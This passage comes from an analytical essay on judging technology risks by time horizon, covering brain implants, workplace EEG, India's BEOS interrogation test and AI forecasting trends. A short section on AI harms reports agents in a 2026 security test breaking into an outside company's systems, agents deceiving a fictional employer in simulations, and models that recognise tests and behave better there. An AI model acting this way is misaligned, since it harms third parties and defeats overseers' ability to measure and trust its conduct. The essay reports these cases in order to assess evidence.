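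The reasoning multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of lives at stake. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future. A measure that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives on average, more than a measure certain to save 100,000 people today. If the imagined future is large enough, it outweighs any present harm. Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities are personal judgements about events without precedent, and that the calculation has no place for violations of rights. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann uses the word "foreshortening" for treating a merely possible future as one that already demands action.

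They also argue that this reasoning suits AI companies. A company can fund research on a distant catastrophe without harming its current products, but a rule against discrimination or manipulation would affect sales now. As evidence of influence, they report that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme also placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes the result as a "visibility gap" between real consequences and speculative risks.

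It is fair to criticise the arithmetic, but many people who fear extreme risk do not rely on it. A 5 per cent chance of extinction implies an expected loss of about 400 million people from today's population alone. The evidence on money and access shows that people worried about extreme risk have resources and contacts, but to establish a distraction it would also have to show that other work lost support as a result. The $336 million might otherwise have gone to work on bias, or to something unrelated to AI.

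Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the critics' argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm. According to this argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies and politicians towards future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harm. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of risk. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, but that doesn't make their questions unreasonable.

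The effect on public opinion is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Participants were assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about either the catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that they would differ between groups in content but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

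Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain. The published figures for that experiment imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely.

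*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that these experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether it occurs in funding, expertise and regulation. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking them to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". A participant can give every risk a high rating, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on two problems, and a legislature has a limited number of sitting days. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, not to years of coverage, and the participants were members of the public, not funders or legislators.

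Evidence on lawmaking is only beginning to appear. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 18 reports that AI committees of US states had published. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although 48 per cent of the research papers used for comparison did. Discrimination and toxic content were covered in 61 per cent of the reports. In these committees, at least, attention to extreme risk had not displaced attention to present harm. The reports gave more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks of any kind, so enthusiasm for the technology may do more than concern about extreme risk to reduce the time officials spend on present harm.

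Some states, however, have since passed laws on extreme risk. Encode AI's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen* reports that from 1 January 2027 Illinois will require large AI companies to set safety standards and disclose more about their work, under provisions that mirror legislation in California and New York. To learn whether such laws displace others, a researcher would have to compare similar states with and without a law on catastrophic risk, looking at their bills on discrimination or privacy and the staff time those bills received.

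Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise people for long. They report that concern rises more when messages describe closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction does not easily draw public attention away from present harms, and groups that fear extinction have a practical reason to discuss those harms too.

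### How the labels have aged

Baum noted in 2020 that his periods were relative to the time of writing and would shift. Concerns about employment have already shifted in part. His paper records that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had classed "wide-scale loss of jobs" as a long-term issue. By November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues were treating disruption to employment as a "proximate" harm, and 44 per cent of the state reports that Migineishvili and colleagues studied mention growing inequality or worsening jobs. The shift is only partial because disruption is milder than wide-scale loss.

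General-purpose AI has moved further since 2018, when Baum could describe it as the project of a small minority of researchers, who accepted that their work might have little immediate use. A single large language model can now draft a bill, answer residents' questions about public services, summarise a patient's records and help teach a class. The state committees list all four uses among the benefits of AI. Companies that openly aim at human-level AI sell such models as products, so the commercial incentive that Baum raised as a possibility now exists.

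Self-direction was another criterion for separating the horizons. Baum quoted an earlier definition by Edward Parson and colleagues, in which medium-term AI "is not self-directed" and remains largely under human control. Today's AI agents are hard to classify by this criterion because they choose many of their own steps towards a goal that a person has set.

Forecasts of the futurists' central fear now often give an early date, so "long-term" is a poor name for them, whether or not they are right. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises two 2025 publications, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for predicting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

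Baum's definitions have also become harder to apply. In early 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, a statement that Loi and colleagues cite as an example of treating the technology as inevitable. If Altman was right, such AI was already near-term by Baum's test, because developers had a clear path to it, and also long-term, because of what it would be able to do, which would leave no medium term between the two.

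## Establishing what is in use now

Claims about the present should be the easiest to check, since the devices, customers and records all exist. People still get them wrong, often by citing a document that proves less than they think. In November 2026 Neuralink announced that it had "received FDA approval to launch LINK", which is a clinical trial. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* points out that the implant is still experimental, and that even a successful trial would not automatically allow the company to sell it.

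### A ladder of evidence

To avoid this mistake, an assessor can ask how far a technology has come and which document shows it. The table lists six rungs.

| Rung | What has happened | Document that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Works in a laboratory | Researchers have produced the result under controlled conditions | A paper that gives the methods and data |
| In a trial | Volunteers use it under a study plan | A trial registration, with enrolment figures from the company or hospital |
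| Authorised | A regulator permits its sale for a stated purpose | The regulator's decision |
| On sale | A customer has obtained it | A purchase record, or a dated report of the first commercial use |
| Widely used | Many people use it | A count with a date, a definition and a traceable origin |
| Works in ordinary use | It does what its maker claims, for ordinary users | An independent study that checks its results against the truth |

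On this ladder, "in use now" normally starts at the "on sale" rung rather than at authorisation, because a company can win approval and never deliver a device. Technologies also skip rungs, so each rung needs its own supporting document. A headband can often go on sale without a medical regulator's approval if its maker claims no medical benefit, and police can adopt an interrogation method that no independent team has tested.

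Who wrote the document also matters. A company knows better than anyone how many implants it has sold, but it has an interest in making them appear to work well.

### Brain implants

GAO counted fewer than 70 people worldwide who had used an implant that decodes brain signals as of September 2024, all of them in clinical trials. More than 200,000 had received an implant that stimulates the brain, for conditions such as Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. The larger figure counts a different kind of device, so it is not evidence that companies can read thoughts.

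Newer totals are less reliable. BCI Intel's *How Many People Have Brain Implants?* (2026), a page on a website that tracks the industry, counts about 100 people with decoding implants in March 2026. Its heading refers to implants inside the cortex, but its text also includes implants on the cortex. NEO, which rests on the membrane around the brain, might fit neither description. The page separately mentions more than 100 people whose brain activity surgeons recorded with temporary electrodes during an operation. Including them would double the total, although none of them uses an implant.

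Figures from individual trials give a firmer minimum. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*, and more than 30 by November. *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, from the hospital-based UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, confirms the British participants independently of the company. The NEO trial implanted the device in another 32 people. The two companies therefore account for at least 62 people, almost as many as GAO found across the field two years earlier, so a world total of 100 or more is plausible.

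These are counts of people who have ever received an implant. The number who use one today must be lower, since some trial participants have had theirs removed. Risk assessors need the current number to estimate how many people a security flaw could affect, and the total number of operations to estimate how often surgery causes infection.

NEO has got further through the regulatory process than any of the American devices. On 13 March 2026 China's medical regulator approved the coin-sized wireless implant and its grasping glove as a Class III device, the highest-risk category. Scientific American reports that the approval covers people with spinal cord injuries who still have some upper-arm function. It doesn't cover people who have lost all arm movement or who want an implant to help them speak.

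Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that all 32 trial patients improved their grasp. The university's Huashan Hospital helped lead the trial, so the account is not independent. The article doesn't give the size of the improvement or mention a comparison group. One patient trained for at least six hours a day after his operation, which may explain part of his progress, although his recovery had stalled for four years before the implant. The article also says he gave up the device two years after his operation, but the operation took place only sixteen months before publication.

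A result of 32 out of 32 is weaker evidence than "100 per cent" suggests. If NEO helped only 91 per cent of patients, a trial of this size would have about a one-in-twenty chance of recording no failures. A complication that affects one patient in fifty would also have about an even chance of not appearing among 32 patients. The first commercial patient received NEO only in July, so nobody yet knows how it performs over years of ordinary use.

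### EEG for consumers and employers

Companies already sell EEG headsets directly to the public. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) describes their marketing for wellness, gaming and productivity. Buyers use wearable devices to track stress, sleep and concentration, according to ИноСМИ's *Антиутопия близко* (2026), a Russian translation of a *New York Times* article. These buyers are hard to count because writers often group EEG with other products. UN News (2025), for example, discusses headbands together with watches and ear pods that monitor heart rate and sleep. A watch that measures a pulse doesn't record brain activity, so sales figures for "wearables" would greatly overstate the use of EEG.

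The evidence about workplaces is harder to interpret. Global Issues lists them among the places that neurotechnology devices "are now entering, or may enter", which doesn't separate current use from possible future use. Some workplaces do use the devices. Mining and haulage companies have bought EEG headwear that warns when a driver is becoming drowsy. Those purchases show that the technology is on the market, but not how many workers wear it or whether it prevents accidents.

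The software in these headsets separates the EEG signal into slower and faster rhythms, compares their strength and turns the result into a score. "Tired" and "focused" are therefore inferences. The inference is better supported for fatigue, because brain rhythms slow as a person falls asleep, and sleep laboratories use these changes to identify stages of sleep. Concentration has no comparably clear signature. A person can also concentrate on a spreadsheet, a conversation or a daydream, and the difference matters to an employer. Blinking and clenching the jaw also produce electrical signals, which can be larger than those from the brain.

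The average reading from a hundred tired drivers can differ clearly from the average of a hundred rested ones while many of the individual readings overlap, so one driver's reading may not show whether that driver is tired. Andrew (2025), in *Neurotechnologies in the Justice System*, warns about drawing conclusions about individuals from group differences in court cases, and an employer who scores workers faces the same problem.

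Small error rates also add up over a working day. Suppose a headband checks a driver once a minute for eight hours and wrongly reports fatigue in 1 per cent of checks. A driver who stays alert throughout would get about five false alarms per shift. He may learn to ignore the device, or his manager may conclude that he is unfit to drive. To show that the headband works in ordinary use, its maker would need to test it on drivers whose data were not used to design it. The test should compare alerts with an independent sign of fatigue, such as slow reactions or drifting out of a lane. To claim that the headband improves safety, the maker would also need evidence that accidents fell.

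The Australian Human Rights Commission has recommended banning workplace neurotechnology except to address the most serious safety risks in high-risk industries, according to Disability Insider (2025). The exception makes sense only for devices that detect those risks reliably. If the devices are unreliable, workers give up their privacy and get little safety in return.

Companies' use of the recordings is only partly known. The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for the protection of brain data, examined the privacy policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. According to ИноСМИ, more than half expressly allow the company to pass users' personal data to third parties. A privacy policy shows what a company reserves the right to do, but proving that it sold brain recordings would take a contract, a leak or an official investigation.

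Montana, Colorado and California have passed laws protecting neural data, so UN News went too far in stating that manufacturers were free to sell or pass on such data "without restriction". But protection elsewhere in the United States is weak. GAO notes that the country has no comprehensive federal privacy law and that its health-privacy law does not cover data that companies collect for nonclinical purposes.

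### Brain-based interrogation

Police in India have used EEG to question suspects since the 2000s, although the evidence that the method works is poor. They use a test called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS), which the company Axxonet developed with a state forensic laboratory in Gujarat. An examiner first interviews the police and the suspect and divides each account into short first-person phrases, such as "I took a knife". The suspect then listens to the phrases while wearing an EEG headset. Software analyses the recording for signs of "experiential knowledge", meaning knowledge from taking part in an event rather than hearing about it. The examiner looks for a run of these signs across the main steps of the crime.

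There is good evidence that police use BEOS widely. Axxonet's *Brain Signature Profiling Using B.E.O.S* (2019) lists 412 cases and 605 people at two laboratories up to 2018. ThePrint's *Police used brain forensics in 700 cases*, which reprints a 2025 investigation from the journal *Science*, found at least 700 police investigations that had used it. The two figures are compatible because the later one covers more years and at least five other state laboratories have either run the tests or bought the system. One laboratory recently paid about $118,000 for it. Forensic scientists from India have also promoted the method in South America, Africa and elsewhere in Asia. One of them trained police officials in Guyana and says they are buying the system.

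Evidence that BEOS works comes mainly from a study by the state laboratory that helped develop it. The study ran from 2006 to 2008, after police had applied the test in hundreds of real cases. No peer-reviewed journal has published it. About half of the 110 participants broke into a room and stole from a piggy bank, while the others only learned the facts of the theft. The test identified about 90 per cent of the thieves and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the others.

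Those figures would be much less impressive in a real investigation. Suppose police test 20 suspects, one of whom is guilty. At the study's rates, they would flag on average 0.9 guilty people and 0.95 innocent ones, so a flagged suspect would be slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. In the study, half the participants were "guilty", so about 95 per cent of those flagged were too. The 5 per cent error rate is also uncertain, because only about three innocent people were flagged. The result is compatible with a true rate of 15 per cent, at which three-quarters of the flagged suspects in the example would be innocent.

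In 2008, a committee of neuroscientists assembled by the Indian government raised a more basic objection. It found no peer-reviewed research to support the idea of "experiential knowledge", and found that irrelevant phrases were just as likely as relevant ones to produce the signal taken as evidence of it. If that is right, the software does not detect participation in a crime. The committee advised against using BEOS as evidence in court. Four months after it finished its review, the forensic authorities disbanded it, arguing that some of its members had not visited the laboratories.

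Axxonet replies that investigators always check BEOS results against other evidence, and that a foreign police force obtained excellent results in a field trial. The company says the trial is confidential, so outsiders cannot assess it. Supporters add that the test is more humane than torture, which Indian police have often used. *Evidence of memory from brain data* gives this comparison some weight, arguing that the value of weak evidence depends partly on the alternatives. But police can also use a brain test coercively. Abdul Wahid Shaikh, who was arrested as a suspect in the 2006 Mumbai train bombings and acquitted nine years later, told *Science* that the authorities sometimes forced the tests on him.

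*Evidence of memory from brain data* cites a laboratory in Maharashtra that reported at least ten confessions among more than 75 people tested. These confessions do not settle the question either, because an innocent person may confess after hearing that a machine has found the crime in his memory.

In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that police may not force a suspect to take such a test, and that the results alone cannot serve as evidence. Suspects may still consent, and some ask for BEOS in the hope of clearing their names, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). But the ruling does not reliably indicate how courts use the tests. ThePrint describes a 2018 bail hearing in which a judge released a headmaster accused of raping a seven-year-old pupil, writing that BEOS and two other tests had enabled him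 to reach a conclusion. The Supreme Court later overturned the release on procedural grounds. In another case, a court refused bail to a man whose test, taken seven years after the crime, had suggested guilt.

An older American method, "brain fingerprinting", has been better tested. It relies on the P300, a brain response that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something meaningful. Its inventor, Lawrence Farwell, reported no errors. Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012), in *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, called his account of the science misleading. One of them, Emanuel Donchin, had worked with Farwell on the original experiments.

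Afzali, Seren‐Grace and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP‐based technique Brain Fingerprinting*, then tested the method independently, using Farwell's equipment and training. Each volunteer took a test about an event from their own life or from someone else's. Of 31 students, the method classified 27 correctly and one wrongly, and the researchers excluded the other three. Of 17 men on parole, who took tests about real crimes, it classified eight correctly and wrongly indicated that one knew about a crime. The results for three were inconclusive, three others could not complete the test, and the researchers excluded two.

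A seller could describe the parolee results as 89 per cent accurate, because eight of the nine definite verdicts were right. For a police force that wants to know how often the test gives a correct answer, the figure is 47 per cent, or eight out of 17. Afzali and colleagues see potential in the method but do not consider it a robust way to detect crime.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres devoted a report to neurotechnology in justice systems, *Human rights in the administration of justice* (A/81/351), dated 27 August 2026. He recommends that states prohibit compulsory or coercive use, including brain-based lie detection and any decoding said to reveal thoughts, intentions or memories. According to Inside BCI, he wants independent scientists to check a neurotechnology's reliability, known limitations and suitability for the people concerned before a court admits evidence from it. The recommendations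 do not bind governments. The Australian Human Rights Commission would go further in Australia, with a moratorium on neurotechnology in criminal justice until a law reform inquiry has taken place.

Canadian courts have considered evidence about the brain in criminal and civil cases without treating it as decisive, according to Guterres's report, as described in the University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler’s research on neuroscientific evidence in law*.

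News coverage of the UN report concentrated on mind-reading. Klawans (2026), in *The UN warns about ‘mind-reading’ technology*, assures readers that their inner thoughts are "mostly safe for now". That is reasonable as far as decoding goes, but it misses the present danger, since a test can help to keep someone in jail without reading any thoughts. The harm from unreliable tests belongs in the "in use now" band. A reliable test could leave suspects unable to keep a secret, but that harm belongs in a later band. A lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation expects an "unbeatable lie detector" eventually, but nobody has demonstrated one.

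BEOS is the reverse of the speech implant, which has careful measurements of its accuracy but no users outside a study.

### AI models and reported harms

AI models can move from a company's laboratory to millions of users in a day, and most countries require no approval like the one NEO needed. Anyone can test a released model, but leading AI companies also keep stronger models to themselves, and outsiders usually know these only through the companies' own statements or a few results they choose to publish.

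An unreleased model can already damage a company's systems or leak its data if the company's engineers rely on it for their daily work. A claim that criminals are using the same model would need evidence that they have access to it. Assessors who look only at released models will underestimate what already exists. They will also overestimate what the public can do if they treat every published result as a product.

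Reports of harm need similar care. A lawsuit establishes that someone alleges a harm. An investigation that includes computer logs can establish what an AI agent did, while a staged test shows how it behaved in a situation researchers designed. Tests can also cause real, documented harm, as when AI agents taking part in a 2026 security evaluation broke into an outside company's systems. When an agent deceives a fictional employer in a simulation, nobody is harmed, but the result is a reason to look for the same behaviour in ordinary use.

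An agent may misbehave more or less often in ordinary use than in tests. If it breaks a rule in 3 per cent of test scenarios, the rate in everyday tasks may be far lower, because testers choose situations that tempt it to do so. The rate could also be higher, because some models recognise tests and may behave better in them. Even a very low rate can matter at scale. If agents carry out ten million tasks a day, one serious error in every 100,000 tasks would mean 100 serious errors a day. To measure the real rate, a company would have to check a random sample of ordinary sessions and publish the number of errors and the number of sessions checked.

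## Judging what research suggests within about five years

Forecasters cannot check a claim about 2031 against a purchase record or a computer log, so they rely on how fast a measured quantity has been changing, how far a device has got towards approval, or what informed people expect. Each kind of evidence requires a different method and tends to fail in a different way.

| Method | Inputs | Steps | Output | Where it fails |
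|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Repeated measurements of one quantity | Fit a growth rate to past values and continue it | A value for a given date | The rate changes, or the measure misses what matters |
| Following a device | Trial and approval records | Find the stage it has reached and add the time earlier devices took from there | A range of approval dates | Few devices are comparable, and abandoned ones drop out of the records |
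| Pooling forecasts | Dated probabilities from many people | Ask precise questions, take the median, score it later | A probability | The forecasters share a blind spot |

### Extending a measured trend

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely used trends in AI. Its researchers time skilled people on software and research tasks, then give the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The model itself may need far less time than a person would to do the same work. METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter and more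 useful to a manager deciding how much work to hand over without review.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can describe the trend by its doubling time and extend it:

growth factor = 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time in months)

METR (2026) estimated that AI models' time horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, but every 130.8 days for models released since 2023. The table projects sixty months ahead, to November 2030, from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4.9 hours, and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

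| Doubling time | Growth factor over sixty months | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 33,000 | 80 working years |
| 130.8 days (models since 2023) | about 16,000 | 39 working years |
| 196.5 days (whole record) | about 630 | 18 working months |
| 7 months | about 380 | 11 working months |

Over one year, doubling times of four and seven months increase the length of tasks AI can complete by factors of 8 and 3.3, which is a tolerable disagreement. Over five years, the results differ by a factor of 86, which is the difference between a project that takes one person most of a year and one that takes two people their entire careers. Errors in the starting point matter much less. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, but that fourfold gap is only about two doublings, or eight to fourteen months of progress.

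There is no neutral way to choose the rate, because the full record has more data points but the recent one may better reflect how companies now train their models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time for 2025 alone at roughly three and a half months, which would raise the figure in the table's top row above 140,000.

METR is also running short of tasks that the newest models fail, so its measurements are becoming less precise just as the forecasts that depend on them become more important. Metavert found in October 2026 that METR had last logged an update to its results on 8 May. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some model releases or measure them late.

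Even a perfect measurement of a model's horizon would cover only part of what a risk assessor needs. The tasks come from software and research, but a person's working day also includes vague instructions, colleagues who change their minds and jobs with no clear test of success. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, add that nobody knows which horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. The measure also omits the price of running the model and the laws and habits that decide whether anyone uses it, including whether a hospital would give it access to records.

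The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader, merging scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year before that. Extending the two rates for five years gives gains of 70 and 30 points. Seventy points is roughly the distance between LLaMA-33B, a modest model that Meta released in February 2023, and the best public model of November 2026. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but not of what a model 70 points better than today's could do.

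Epoch's data also allow a test of the method on the past. A forecaster who had extended the older trend to June 2026 would have expected a top score of about 144, but the actual score was 162. Even with correct measurements, the forecast would have been about 18 points too low in less than two years, because the rate changed.

A forecast over a few months did better. Epoch's trend line, fitted to data from 1 September 2026, gave a score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90 per cent range of 164 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch's newsletter reported a score of 174, at the top of the range. Such a range allows for scatter around the line and error in fitting it, but not for the chance of another change of rate, which is the larger danger over five years.

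Progress can also depend on what developers train for. Epoch AI studied whether AI capabilities had accelerated and found faster progress on three of four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on that setting in recent training, which may explain the result, although there is only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The trend is therefore good evidence that AI models will do much longer software tasks in 2031 than they do now, but weak evidence for any particular number and weaker still for claims about work that looks nothing like the tests.

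### Following an implant to approval

A new implant usually goes through a small feasibility study, a larger "pivotal" trial meant to prove that it is safe and useful, and then a regulator's review. Past implants give some idea of how long this takes.

| Implant | First human use | Approval for sale | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| William House's cochlear implant, for deafness | 1961 | 1984 (US) | 23 |
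| Deep brain stimulation, for tremor | 1987 | 1997 (US) | 10 |
| NeuroPace's closed-loop stimulator, for epilepsy | 2004 | 2013 (US) | 9 |
| NEO, for grasping with a powered glove | 2023 | 2026 (China) | about 2½ |
| Electrodes inside the cortex, for controlling a computer | 2004 | None in the US by September 2026 | 22 so far |

Five cases are too few for a reliable average, and a table of only approved implants would be too encouraging because it would omit devices that their makers abandoned before approval. The last row partly corrects for this by following a type of implant that several companies have tried to commercialize, rather than a single product.

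The need for surgery limits how fast early trials of brain implants can proceed. Every participant needs a brain operation, and regulators want to see how the first few people fare before they allow more. More funding cannot shorten the follow-up, because infections, loosened electrodes and weakening signals can appear months or years later. A study of Neuralink's first participant that ended on the day he first moved a cursor would have missed one such problem. Many of the implant's threads pulled back from the brain tissue in the weeks after surgery, and the company had to adjust its software to recover the lost performance.

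Manufacturing is also slow, because a regulator approves a particular device made in a particular way. A company that changes the electrode or its seal after the trial may have to repeat some of the tests. The factory must also produce sterile devices that last for years in the warm, salty conditions of the body, and laboratory ageing tests can only partly replace waiting to see how long they last.

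Suppose a company takes a year to implant its first ten patients and follows the last of them for a year. It spends six months planning a pivotal trial, eighteen months recruiting for it and another year on follow-up. Preparing the application takes six months and the review takes a year. The total is six and a half years. If the company halves recruitment time by doubling the number of surgical teams, it saves nine months. Better AI may improve the decoder several times during those years but would hardly shorten the process. An assessor should therefore not rely on the growth rates of AI models to predict when the implants that use them will arrive.

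NEO shows that a much faster route exists. Its electrodes rest outside the brain tissue and its task is simple, so both safety and benefit are easier to demonstrate. Neuralink's threads, by contrast, enter the cortex. If Neuralink takes nine or ten years from its first human implant in January 2024, US approval would come in 2033 or 2034, whereas the company's own documents give 2029. More than thirty people already have the implant, so approval by 2031 is a reasonable claim for the five-year band, but 2029 looks early. Paradromics' speech implant, which had its first speaking user in 2026, would need to take about half the usual American time to arrive by 2031, which puts it near the edge of the band.

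### What Facebook and Neuralink promised

Companies often announce dates before a device has reached the first stage of this process. In April 2017 Regina Dugan, who led a research laboratory at Facebook, told the company's developers that Facebook was working on a system for typing 100 words a minute directly from the brain, without surgery, and hoped to have it working within a couple of years. In July 2021 Facebook stopped developing the headset and acknowledged that such a product was still a long way off.

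Facebook turned to a wristband that picks up the electrical activity of muscles. The company, by then called Meta, put one on sale with a pair of display glasses in September 2025. Eight years after the announcement, consumers could control a computer with slight hand movements, which is useful, but they could not type from the brain. Even the speech implant described earlier averages only 56 words a minute in daily use.

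Facebook planned to shine light through the skull and measure changes in the blood, a slow signal like the one fMRI uses. When it announced its target date, nobody had used this method to decode words at close to the speed Facebook was aiming for. An assessor in 2017 who required a working result in people would have kept the claim out of the five-year band.

Neuralink's dates come mostly from Elon Musk's public statements.

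| When Musk spoke | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | A product for severe brain injuries in about four years | No US approval for sale by September 2026 |
| April 2017 | Use by people without a disability in eight to ten years | Company now hopes for a first healthy recipient by 2030 |
| July 2019 | A first human implant by the end of 2020 | January 2024 |
| November 2022 | A first human implant in about six months | FDA permission for a trial in May 2023, implant after fourteen months |
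| January 2025 | Twenty or thirty more implants that year | About eighteen |

In 2019 Musk announced a wait of about seventeen months, but the actual wait was four and a half years, about three times as long. After his 2022 statement, the wait was a little over twice what he had announced. His forecast for 2025, made once three people had the implant, was closer, and the number of operations fell only a couple short of the lower end of his range. Announced dates seem to become more reliable after the first human use, when the company can extrapolate from its own surgical schedule. A few statements by one man are weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern is consistent with the reasons trials are slow.

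### Pooling dated forecasts

Without a good trend or a comparable device, assessors can ask many people for probabilities. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this in 2022 with 169 participants, including subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The tournament had 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 were known by 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the forecasts.

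On AI, both groups expected much slower progress. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
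| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3-in-100,000 chance of seeing all of them. But an unexpected improvement in language models would make all four more likely, so the result is closer to one large surprise than to four. Still, that surprise was about the subject that mattered most.

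The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide removed directly from the air, the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. Plants that make hydrogen or capture carbon need construction, money and customers, and in that respect they resemble implants more than software.

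Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change or to continue the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Pooling forecasts partly cancels individual errors but cannot remove an error that everyone shares. People's accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of extreme risk by 2100, so a good five-year record is not a reason to trust someone's view of the end of the century.

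A later survey drew on people who followed AI more closely. Epoch AI reports the results for 421 forecasters, most of them readers of an AI newsletter, who predicted the state of the field at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
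| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group's benchmark forecasts were moderately wrong, some too high and others too low. Its forecasts of revenue and public concern were much worse. Skill in forecasting test scores may therefore not extend to forecasting effects on society, which matters for assessing risk. The group also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high" that year, and OpenAI did so.

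The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems by 2030. AI had already reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a panel member, had forecast 23 per cent for the end of 2026.

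The wording of a question can mislead as badly as a poor forecast. One of the panel's early questions asked members to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its launch report after critics objected that it presented the answers as probabilities of the outcomes themselves, which can be very different. For example, someone who is 70 per cent sure that progress will be slow may expect that, if it is, 90 per cent of the panel will later say so.

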